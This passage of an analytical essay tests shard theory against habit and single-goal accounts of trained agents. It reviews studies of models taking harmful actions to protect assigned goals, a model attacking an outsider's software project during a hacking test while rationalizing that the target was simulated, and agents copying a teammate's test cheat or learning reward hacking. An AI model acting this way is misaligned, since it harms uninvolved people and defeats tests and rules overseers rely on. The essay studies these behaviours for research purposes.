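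Even so, the model was somewhat drawn to the key itself. When a grid had two equally short paths and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A model that ignored the key and had no other reason to favor either path would pick it up about half the time. These grids had no door, so the key had lost its usual benefit, which makes this something like an outcome-devaluation test. On this reading, the model pursued the goal square flexibly but also had a habit of collecting keys.

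The researchers also trained probes, which are small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model and the goal square, along with several of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This is evidence that the model represented an outcome, contrary to the habit account. But the instructions had named the goal square, and the model could hardly have followed them without representing it. The finding therefore shows that a language model can pursue a goal in a given context, but not that training gave it any goals of its own.

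Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined how a model weighs an assigned goal against the harm needed to protect it. They combined 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 conflicts, in each of which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to commit the harm or give up the goal. Separately, they asked the model which of two losses was worse and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to give each goal and harm a score. They then predicted the model's choices with

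d ≈ α + β_G G − β_H H

where d is the log-odds of choosing the harm, G is the importance of the goal and H is the severity of the harm. The constants α, β_G and β_H are the same for every conflict.

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. Allowing the effect of a goal to depend on the particular harm raised the figure only to 59%. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm therefore influenced the model in opposite directions, and their effects roughly added up. This resembles the bidding formula, in which adding up the bids was only an assumption. However, an agent with a single ranking of outcomes could weigh gains and losses in the same way.

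The bidding formula and the single ranking differ in what should happen when the context changes. Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios and compared the log-odds with those for the bare questions:

d_scenario ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 d_bare

For example, in a conflict with bare log-odds of 5, the model's chance of choosing the harm falls from 99% to about 12%. The slope of 1.10 is close to 1, so the scenarios mainly shifted the log-odds toward refusal by a constant amount. If they had made the model's existing concerns less active, the slope would have been well below 1. The shift could come from a shard that opposes harm in general and becomes active in realistic situations. Another possible cause is that the model recognized the scenarios as typical of safety tests. The order of the conflicts also changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

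In the same scenarios, the model also chose the harm more often when it had to act by calling a software tool (74%) than when it described its next action in a sentence (48%). This gap is a concern for anyone who relies on what models say they would do. But when the model first picked an option and then acted on it through a tool, the action nearly always matched. It acted harmfully 98% of the time after a harmful choice and about 3% of the time after a refusal. A stated choice can therefore be a good guide to action, at least when the action directly follows the choice in a simple format.

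In the most realistic version, the model worked in a simulated mailbox and had to discover the conflict by reading messages. Only 3% of these runs ended in harm, compared with 45% when the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal. The low rate is weak evidence of restraint, because 84% of the mailbox runs ended in neither harm nor refusal. In many of these, the model may have missed the opportunity. The same problem would affect a coding agent that never opened the notes about tonight's tests.

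Since the prompt assigned the goals, the model could have been following instructions as it understood them. The study also offered only one harmful way to protect each goal, so it doesn't show whether the model would have looked for another if that one had failed.

### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with access to the internet. Pursuing an aim that no one had explicitly assigned in that form, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had no connection with the test, and described the people involved as part of the exercise. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm had resulted.

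Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the situation in simulation. Models on long tasks regularly condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let one copy of the model continue and asked another about the maintainer.

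With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in some situations that they described as harmful when asked.

On the shard account, a direct question activates the model's concern about harm, while a long and difficult task activates its aim of finishing, and the concern then has little influence. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks.

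But judging an action harmful is different from deciding against it. For example, people who call speeding dangerous still speed. If the model's only goal is to complete its tasks, it can answer the question correctly without hindering that goal, then continue the attack. The replays would be stronger evidence for context-dependent values if the researchers had asked the model to make the same decision in both settings, with the same consequences.

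The evidence also isn't a devaluation test. Learning that the maintainer was real made the attack more harmful, but it didn't make a solution to the hacking challenge less valuable. The model may have persisted because it thought the attack would help, though its persistence might look like habit because attacking someone outside the exercise was a doubtful way to solve the challenge.

Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers compiled 15 clearly invalid arguments like this one, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. It also became more likely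 to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If shards influence which thoughts come up, as Chan suggested, an active aim of finishing could produce such one-sided arguments. But a single goal could bias the reasoning in the same way. A habit of attacking explains the arguments less well, because a model that simply responded to a cue would not need to justify the attack. The model might have learned to make excuses out of habit too, but then the excuses should not so consistently match whatever would let it continue.

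A larger experiment with 100 simulated hacking challenges gives better evidence against habit. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts on the permitted target. Mythos 5 then tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rate was 8% or less in the six other models, two of which never tried. When Mythos 5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, and in one excerpt it went through several approaches that had failed before waiting for a new opportunity. Both the shard and single-goal accounts predict this kind of search for other means to the same result.

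The models are hard to compare because they differed in how often they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the runs, so it probably wasn't performing for the testers. When the researchers asked it afterward what the test was for, it named alignment 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often but were much more suspicious, and the researchers could not tell whether their values had improved. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it believed that nobody could be hurt, its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

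### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

Context can also change whether a model does something that its instructions forbid throughout. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and instructed them not to cheat. Of the agents that worked alone, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated anyway.

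Other agents belonged to teams with a shared record of earlier work. If the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Every agent had the same parameters, so the difference had to come from the context.

An agent that sees a cheat work might cheat more because the sight activates a shard for passing tests, or because it always wants its work accepted and has now learned that cheats get through. Vaid found direct support for the second explanation. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told only that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

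The record may also have changed how the agents understood their instructions. Many cited the fact that the cheat had been accepted as a reason to copy it, as if the rule no longer applied. Vaid looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe trained to detect statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed), an accepted cheat in the record scored 0.49, and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35.

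Some variations came close to devaluing the cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The agents were therefore only partly sensitive to whether cheating would succeed. Habit could explain the remaining cheating, as could an aim of passing the visible test regardless of the reviewer's decision. A simpler possibility is that the record showed agents how to cheat. When Vaid gave agents working alone an anonymous piece of code containing a working cheat, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60.

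The cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. But the earlier problem was still in their context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

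The agents had not acquired a lasting habit in the psychologist's sense, because their tendency to cheat lasted only about as long as the transcript that prompted it stayed in view. This fits the shard account's idea of activation, but it also fits the possibility that the agents believed cheating was permitted, since that belief would disappear with the transcript too. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

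### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

Vaid's agents changed their behavior without any training, but the remaining experiment concerns what training strengthens. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found that a model can become more likely to cheat even when it learns only from correct, honest answers.

In one experiment, researchers had a model solve programming problems under instructions that encouraged cheating, then removed the solutions that cheated. They trained the model on the remaining honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them, without the instructions. Afterward the model cheated more, even on problems of the same kind.

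The model's reasoning probably explains this result. Azarbal and colleagues found that half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The model had been thinking about the tests even when it solved the problem properly, and training reinforced that way of thinking along with the solution. Some cheats could have passed the filter, but one of the researchers also checked much of the data by hand and removed the two or three they found.

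A commenter suggested why the reasoning could matter more than the answers. The policy-gradient formula contains the term ∇θ log πθ, and training on examples uses the same term without the reward. The direct push toward an output the model already gives with probability π is proportional to 1 − π. This factor is 0.05 for an honest answer the model would have given 95% of the time anyway, but 0.7 for a line of reasoning it would have produced only 30% of the time. The examples would then change the reasoning much more than the answers.

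This is some of the best evidence from language models for a central claim of shard theory, that training strengthens the computations that took part in a decision and not just the approved behavior. The model never copied a cheating answer in this training, so it can't have learned a simple habit of giving such answers from it. But the training may have strengthened a habit of thought, in which seeing a test leads the model to reason about tests and then use a familiar trick. It may also have strengthened an aim of passing tests. The habit and the aim would produce different behavior if the researchers blocked the familiar trick.

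### Context and means in the same agent

The two-by-two design tests an agent with and without its cue, and with its usual method available and blocked. The table shows how much of this design each study covers.

| Study | Change of context | Obstacle to the usual method | Conditions still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Five writing tasks | None | Method blocked, with and without the cue |
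| Dubiński and colleagues | Cues from training present or absent | None | Method blocked, with and without the cue |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Chat and agentic tasks | None | Method blocked, with and without the cue |
| Arghal and colleagues | None, since the prompt always named the goal | New layouts and a locked door | No cue, with the method open or blocked |
| Jaipersaud and Creager | Bare questions, stories and mailboxes, always with an assigned goal | None | All except cue present and method open |
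| Järviniemi and colleagues | Evidence about the target, and direct questions | Failed attempts and practical obstacles, not varied systematically | No cue, with the method open or blocked |
| Vaid | A teammate's cheat present or absent | None | Method blocked, with and without the cue |
| Azarbal and colleagues | None during testing | None | All except cue present and method open |

The studies that change the context mostly don't interfere with the agent's method, and those that put obstacles in its way keep it on the same task. Mythos 5 looked for new means during hacking challenges, and GPT-4o's misconduct depended on cues from its training, but we can't simply combine these results because the models are different and have different histories. A model could have Mythos 5's flexibility and a goal that is active in every context, or GPT-4o's dependence on cues and a rigid habit.

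Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox setup is fairly close to the full design, because it already varies the presentation while keeping the conflict the same. It would also need a second way for the model to protect the goal when the first is blocked, and a version in which the model has a different job. The goal would have to come from training instead of the prompt. Otherwise, removing the cue would also remove the instruction to pursue the goal, and all three accounts would predict that the model stops pursuing it.

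## Can the shard account be shown to be wrong?

Better experiments could fill the gaps in that table, but they would test the shard account only if some possible result counted against it. Critics doubt that any result would. They object that nobody can define or find a shard, and that the idea is an old one under a new name. They also object that anyone can invent a shard to explain any behavior, and that shards range so widely, from reflexes to planners, that any test result would fit.

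### Defining and finding a shard

Chan wrote in 2022 that shard theory had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying shards in a given agent. He didn't know how to find one in a neural network, or even in himself. One reader of Pope and Turner's essay asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether training ever moves a neuron from one shard to another. Without a precise definition, two people who disagree about whether an agent has a juice-shard have no way to settle the matter.

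The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis thought Pope and Turner were mostly developing a language in which someone could later state a theory. He compared it with Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which people can use to state clearly that smoking causes cancer, or that it doesn't. Turner partly agreed. He thought calling the current version a "theory" may have been a mistake, and conceded that it did not yet make precise predictions, though it made some informal ones.

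Another critic complained that Turner used words like "motivations" without defining them. Turner answered that a prediction can be right or wrong even if the intuitions behind it are informal, and gave his forecasts about the mouse and the cheese as examples. That is true, but a failed forecast of this kind counts mostly against the forecaster rather than the theory, because someone else could have applied the theory just as faithfully and predicted something different.

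Jacob Drori proposed a more exact definition in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. Drori looks for something measurable to stand for each half of Pope and Turner's definition, the context-dependent computations and the similar reinforcement events behind them. The computations become directions in *parameter space*, where a direction is a pattern of changes to the network's parameters, such as raising one by 2 and lowering another by 1. And instead of deciding when two rewards are similar, Drori groups the updates that follow them:

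Δθₜ ≈ Σₖ sₜₖ dₖ

Δθₜ is the update at step *t* of training, each dₖ is a direction from a fixed list, and sₜₖ is the amount of dₖ in that update. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few items on such a list, would find the directions, and each direction would count as a shard. In a coding agent, for example, updates that follow successful edits to test files might share one direction, and updates that follow polite answers might share another.

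The main difficulty is size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, one update takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 updates would need 140 terabytes. The autoencoder would also be enormous, and there may be no short list of directions that can rebuild the updates. Drori, who described the experiment but did not run it, suggests studying only some of the parameters, or training the autoencoder during the reinforcement learning so that it needs only the latest updates. A 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since it found that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a language model's parameters.

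This definition would let researchers find shards without first looking at the behavior they want to explain. But it specifies only where a shard comes from, so a direction that meets it might be active in every context, or might just make the model write shorter sentences. Researchers would still have to subtract the direction from the trained parameters and check whether the model stops pursuing some outcome, and whether it stops mainly in contexts like those that produced the updates.

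The tools for part of this work have improved. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each table of parameters as a sum of very simple pieces. It requires that, for any given input, all but a few pieces can be removed, in any combination, with almost no change to the output. To enforce this, training searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces and adjusts the pieces until removing that combination barely changes the output.

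Many of the resulting pieces had recognizable functions. Two of them together detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned to manually edit how the model predicts words for emotions. So researchers can now find parts of a small network that matter only in certain contexts, which is half of what Drori's definition requires. But this model learned to predict text and never received reward, so the result is not evidence about shards.

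*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a method meant to work on larger models and mentions that it could be used to find which mechanisms further training has changed. Using it to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning would be close to searching for shards. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that demonstrations of parameter decomposition have so far reached about 100 million parameters, and that researchers are still evaluating how to interpret the pieces. Chan's complaint is therefore still correct, but there is now a plausible way to answer it.

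### An old idea under a new name

Ngo said that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thinks its literal content, that a network is a set of heuristics, is roughly what many machine-learning researchers already assume, especially those skeptical of deep learning. The question he finds most interesting is how goal-directed agents emerge from simple heuristics, and he traces even that to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*.

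A reviewer of Pope and Turner's essay thought most of its claims were at least approximately true, but almost none of the true ones were new. The reviewer had already seen them in research on predictive processing, which treats the brain as constantly predicting its input, and in models of the mind as many agents. The new vocabulary also made the older research harder to find. Other readers noticed similarities to theories of consciousness and to work in behavioral economics.

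These complaints about credit and vocabulary are fair, but an unoriginal claim can still be false, and is sometimes easier to test because others have already worked out its consequences. The important question is whether shard theory adds anything an experiment could contradict. One reader mentioned the economist Douglas Bernheim, who holds that people weigh the many sides of their experience only when they have to choose, and that the weights may depend on context. A defender replied that shard theory is a hypothesis about where such preferences come from.

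That reply identifies the main claim shard theory adds to the view that a network is a set of heuristics. Heuristics could activate in any context, but shard theory ties those contexts to the history of reinforcement. Suppose researchers reward one group of agents for reaching an object on white floors and another group for reaching the same object on gray floors. If both groups later pursue it equally on both floors, the result would count against shard theory but not against the view that networks are sets of heuristics.

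Another reader asked what shard theory predicts beyond saying that the brain resembles AlphaGo, the Go program. AlphaGo includes a network that estimates how promising a position is, and its estimates already depend heavily on context. Saying that this network consists of shards probably adds nothing. The value of a stone in the corner may change from one position to another, but only because its effect on the chance of winning changes, while the program's aim stays the same. The shard account predicts that an agent will value the same outcome differently in different contexts, even when the outcome leads to the same further results, which an agent like AlphaGo should not do.

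### A shard for every behavior

Pope and Turner anticipated the complaint that their theory could explain anything, and answered it with an invented claim. In their example, people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, which makes it easier to sell them things or ask them for favors. To explain this, a shard theorist would have to find past rewards that could have produced such a shard. People may have enjoyed looking at sunflowers or walking to a field of them, but that would reinforce looking and walking. Nothing in an ordinary life rewards timidity near sunflowers, so Pope and Turner conclude that the shard doesn't exist and the claim is false.

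One reader was unconvinced and offered a history that would explain timidity around sunflowers. Sunflowers resemble other pleasant things, such as calm countryside, flowers in films and places far from school or work. A person might have learned to be timid in natural surroundings, and sunflowers are a strong symbol of nature. The reader also argued that if shard theory can explain everything, it has no content, but if it can't, it seems to leave out people's general ability to think. Once we add that ability, we can no longer tell which behavior comes from shards.

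The requirement of a reinforcement history does exclude something. The reader's story depends on nature having once rewarded timidity, which is a claim about people's lives that someone could check. But the sunflower example is weak evidence that shard theory makes predictions, because Pope and Turner made up the claim knowing it was false, and most people would doubt it without the theory.

A fairer version would use claims whose truth the shard theorist doesn't know. An experimenter could take 20 little-known findings about how settings affect behavior and toss a coin to decide whether to present each one accurately or reversed. Shard theorists would then sort the true claims from the false ones, using only what they know about how people are usually rewarded. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A second group should sort the same claims using common sense,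 because the theory deserves little credit if it does no better.

Pope and Turner's explanation of Stanley Milgram's experiments shows why the order matters. An authority figure told ordinary people to give someone else what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and many did. Pope and Turner suggest that people learn shards for obedience and cooperation from dealing with parents and teachers, and that an authority figure running an official-looking procedure strongly activates these shards. This also explains why people obey strangers less readily in everyday life. Pope and Turner admit they couldn't have predicted the rate of obedience.

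The shard explanation of Milgram's result is reasonable, but it came decades after the experiment. If most people had refused, a shard theorist could have said that years of face-to-face kindness had produced a strong shard against hurting the person in front of them. A habit of obeying authority explains the result about as well, and so does a single goal of avoiding disapproval. Milgram's variations on the experiment offer a better test, because changes to the setting greatly affected how many people obeyed. Someone who hadn't seen the results could rank the variations by how closely they resemble situations in which children are rewarded for obeying, then compare this ranking with the actual obedience rates.

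The same thing happens with choices about money. Many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant rewards activate different shards, but admit that they have no satisfying explanation of why. Without one, their account only redescribes the choice. A reader suggested that, in most people's lives, promises of later rewards have been kept less reliably than offers of immediate ones. If so, reinforcement history predicts that people who grew up around very reliable adults will be more willing to wait, which could prove false. A single-goal theorist would make the same prediction, since such people have reason to trust promises. The experimenter should therefore also guarantee the later payment and check that everyone believes the guarantee.

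Some results count against the theory. Pope and Turner used shards to explain the *sunk cost fallacy*, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. While writing, they found and reported a pigeon experiment whose result seemed to contradict their explanation. They weren't very worried, because the literature on biases is so large and mixed that probably no theory explains all of it cleanly, and because they might have worked out the theory's consequences for pigeons incorrectly.

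Publishing the result was honest, and one unfavorable experiment shouldn't be enough to reject a broad theory. But the second reason could be given after any failed prediction. It shows that nobody had derived the prediction strictly enough for the result to contradict the theory. The experiment would have been much more informative if two shard theorists had independently derived the same prediction about the pigeons.

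A reader raised two other difficult cases. Female mammals groom and care for their young as soon as they first give birth, and rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. In both cases, the behavior seems to appear before reward could have taught it. Another participant accepted that a version of shard theory based only on learning "loses points" here to theories with more inborn machinery. These cases count against the claim that learning from reward produces nearly all values, but not against the claim that values depend on context and steer toward outcomes, since the rats seek salt only when they need it.

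When a reader asked for predictions that could prove shard theory wrong, a defender answered that the best way to refute it was through its assumptions. The theory would fail if the brain did not do reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built most of the mind's abilities as separate modules. This answer is of limited help, because refuting an assumption removes a reason to believe the theory, but the theory could still be true for another reason. And in an AI agent trained by reinforcement, the assumption about reinforcement is true by construction, so it can't be refuted there. The same defender acknowledged that the theory rules out few values or actions, because almost any value could grow from some history of reinforcement. The theory is therefore much easier to refute in agents whose history is on record than in people, who can usually supply only a few memories of theirs.

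### From reflex to planner

Shards range from reflexes to influences on long plans, and some are active in more situations than others. One might be active only when the agent is hungry and sees a lollipop, while another is active whenever the agent thinks about a certain person. Pope and Turner add that the parts of a single shard don't all steer toward the same kind of future.

This flexibility makes it easy to explain any result of the two-by-two experiment. If the coding agent gives up when it finds the test file locked, we can say it has a simple shard, and if it finds another way, a more developed one. If it also cheats when writing a manual, we can say the shard has become active in more contexts. A theory that fits all these results doesn't help us predict which one will occur.

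Suppose an agent's behavior can be either rigid or flexible and either narrow or broad, which gives four possible results. A vague shard account assigns each result a probability of 25%, so it predicts no better or worse than guessing. A committed version assigns 85% to flexible and narrow behavior and 5% to each of the others. If the behavior turns out to be flexible and narrow, the committed version will have given that result 3.4 times the probability that the vague version did (85/25). If anything else happens, it will have given the actual result only a fifth of the probability that the vague version did (5/25).

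The simplest way to make the shard account testable is to count only developed shards. An agent that gives up at the locked file would then have a habit, whatever its history, and an agent that cheats everywhere would have a single goal. This divides a continuous range in two, as Pope and Turner might object, but we also distinguish children from adults although people grow up gradually. The shard account would cover only the learned behaviors that meet the condition, and we would need to find out how many do.

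A more ambitious reply would keep the whole range from reflex to planning and predict where on it a shard will be. The baby's reflex grew into crude planning as she got juice in more ways. So an agent that always earned its reward with the same edit should have a more rigid shard than one that had to find a new method each time. Researchers could train separate groups of agents with 1, 5 or 25 working methods, then block all of those methods. If the agents trained with 25 methods were no better than the others at finding a new one, that would count against this account of how shards develop. The experimenter would need the usual check on skill, because varied training might also make an agent better at finding methods in general.

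### Why habits and goals have the same problem

Critics sometimes write as if only shard theory could explain everything after the fact. But Shah pointed out in 2018 that we can describe any behavior at all as the pursuit of a single goal. Take any agent and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

If U gives the highest possible score to whatever the agent does at each step, the agent maximizes U perfectly, even if it is a robot that twitches forever. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a twitching creature, but it finds more support for goal-directed behavior in coherence arguments than Shah does.

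Shah meant that we need some further fact to conclude that AI systems have goals, though he didn't deny that they might. A critic replied that training usually grades an agent by later results, so an agent that runs in circles would score badly, and strange functions like this one would not survive. That may well be right, but it is the kind of further fact Shah was asking for.

The construction also works for values that depend on context. The toddler who goes for juice in the kitchen and for her grandfather in the living room maximizes one function of the room and the result:

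U(c, o) = Σᵢ aᵢ(c) · bᵢ(o)

The right-hand side is the bidding formula from earlier. So a defender of the single-goal account can accept every choice that shard theory explains and call U the goal. The two accounts make different predictions only if they add further claims, such as claims about whether an agent in one context will prepare for another.

A habit account can fit any finite record of behavior just as easily, because we can treat what the agent did in each situation as a learned response. If the agent finds a new way to pass the tests, we can add another response. All three accounts can therefore fit everything an agent has done so far, and we can test them only if they rule out some of what it might do next.

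Economists reached a similar conclusion about people with more than one ranking. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) considers someone who chooses from every possible menu drawn from a set of options. If no single ranking explains the choices, several might, with each choice the best available under one of them. Kalai and colleagues worked out the maximum number of rankings this can require.

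Five desserts make 26 menus with at least two options, and four rankings can explain any set of choices from those menus, however erratic. There is always a dessert, say the pear, that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each of the four rankings puts a different one of the other desserts first and the pear second. If the person chooses one of those other desserts, such as cake, the ranking with cake first explains the choice. If the person chooses the pear, at least one other dessert must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing dessert first makes the pear the best one left.

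Kalai and colleagues let a different ranking decide each choice. Shards are more like several selves that all influence the same choice. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) showed that models of this kind typically have no testable implications unless we limit the number of selves, even if we know exactly how the selves' preferences combine. So shard theorists need to supply the missing rule for adding up bids, and also either limit the number of shards or determine it independently of the choices they want to explain.

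*Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) shows that a theory of context can be more exact. Dietrich and List distinguish two ways context can affect what an agent cares about. The agent may care about different properties of its options in different contexts, as the toddler does if she cares about sweetness in the kitchen and company in the living room. Or it may care about properties of the context itself, as she would if she liked juice in the kitchen because that is where one is supposed to drink it. The first case resembles a shard, and the second resembles a goal that refers to the context. Dietrich and List work out what such motives imply for an agent's choices, which nobody has yet done for shards.

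### How many free numbers a shard model can afford

Counting free parameters shows how strict the limit has to be. Suppose an agent chooses among five outcomes in six contexts. A single-goal model gives each outcome one score for all contexts. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set one score to 0, which leaves 4 free parameters. A model with a separate set of scores for each context has 6 × 4 = 24 free parameters. It can match any preferences in the six contexts, and it predicts nothing about a seventh.

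A shard model is somewhere in between. Each shard has 6 activations, one per context, and 4 free bids, since one is again set to 0. Some of these 10 numbers are redundant. For example, doubling all of a shard's bids and halving its activations changes nothing. With *k* shards, *k*² of the 10*k* numbers are redundant, which leaves 10*k* − *k*² free numbers.

| Model | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| One set of scores for all six contexts | 4 |
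| One shard | 9 |
| Two shards | 16 |
| Three shards | 21 |
| Four shards | 24 |
| A separate set of scores for each context | 24 |

With four shards, the model has as many free numbers as the six separate sets of scores and can fit anything they can. If activations can't be negative, it needs five shards to do this. So a theorist who can add a shard whenever a choice is surprising can never be shown wrong about five outcomes. Even a two-shard model has two-thirds as many free numbers as the 24 in the separate sets, so a good fit with two shards would be only modest evidence for the account.

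Training history can reduce the count much further. Suppose researchers measure how different each context is from those in which training reinforced a given shard, and then assume that

aᵢ(c) = e^(−λ dᵢ(c))

Here dᵢ(c) is the measured difference for shard *i*, and λ sets how quickly activation falls as the difference grows. The researchers no longer choose the activations to fit the behavior. Two shards now require 9 numbers, made up of 8 bids and one value of λ. The total would still be 9 for 100 contexts, whereas separate sets of scores would require 400.

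Such a model also predicts choices in new contexts. Suppose the toddler's dining room is about equally similar to the places where she has had juice and the places where she has played with her grandfather, so that both activations are 0.5. Juice then scores 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 and her grandfather 0.5 × 8 = 4.0. She should choose the juice, but much less reliably than in the kitchen, where it leads by 6.6. If she goes to her grandfather in the dining room nearly every time, the model is wrong, and its author can't repair it by adjusting an activation.

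The author could still cheat by changing the measure of difference, for example by calling insecure code and threats against humanity similar because both involve malice. Researchers must therefore settle the measure first. They could use ratings from people who don't know the results, or the distance between the network's internal activity in the two contexts. Brown and Young came close to this standard with their maze agents, since their model had to account for every agent's preferences with one small set of shared numbers. The model had no term for context, but someone could add one and check whether it improves predictions for agents left out of the fitting.

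### Results that would count against the account

A failed prediction about one agent would show only that this agent lacks the proposed shard. Refuting the general claim that reinforcement usually produces shards would require testing many agents. Suppose researchers reward 20 different behaviors, each in a separate agent, and test each agent for the corresponding shard. If at least half of all such behaviors came from shards, and the tests rarely missed one, there would be at most about a 2% chance that five or fewer of the 20 would pass. Defenders of the claim would have to agree beforehand on what counts as passing.

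The following results would count against the account, as long as the researchers record their predictions before seeing the data and check that the agent has the skill and information it needs.

- **The agent pursues the outcome everywhere.** The researchers list the contexts in which the shard should be active and those in which it should not. The agent then pursues the outcome about as often in both, using whatever means each context offers. This would favor a single goal.
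- **Training history doesn't predict activation.** The researchers rank new contexts by their similarity to those in which the agent earned reward, and the strength of the agent's pursuit doesn't follow the ranking. It would be even worse for the account if two groups of agents, rewarded for the same outcome in different contexts, ended up pursuing it in the same ones.
- **The means don't vary.** In a context where the shard should be fully active, the agent repeats its trained methods after the researchers have blocked them, although it is able to find a new one. This would favor habit.
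- **The behavior outlasts the value of its outcome.** The researchers name the outcome, make it worthless to the agent and confirm this in the same context, but the agent goes on producing it.
- **The model fails in new contexts.** The researchers fix the number of shards and fit the model to some contexts. In the others, it predicts choices no better than one set of scores for all contexts does.
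- **Removing the supposed shard has the wrong effect.** The researchers find a direction in the training updates, as Drori proposes, and subtract it from the trained network. The agent's pursuit of the outcome weakens no more in the contexts that produced those updates than it does elsewhere.
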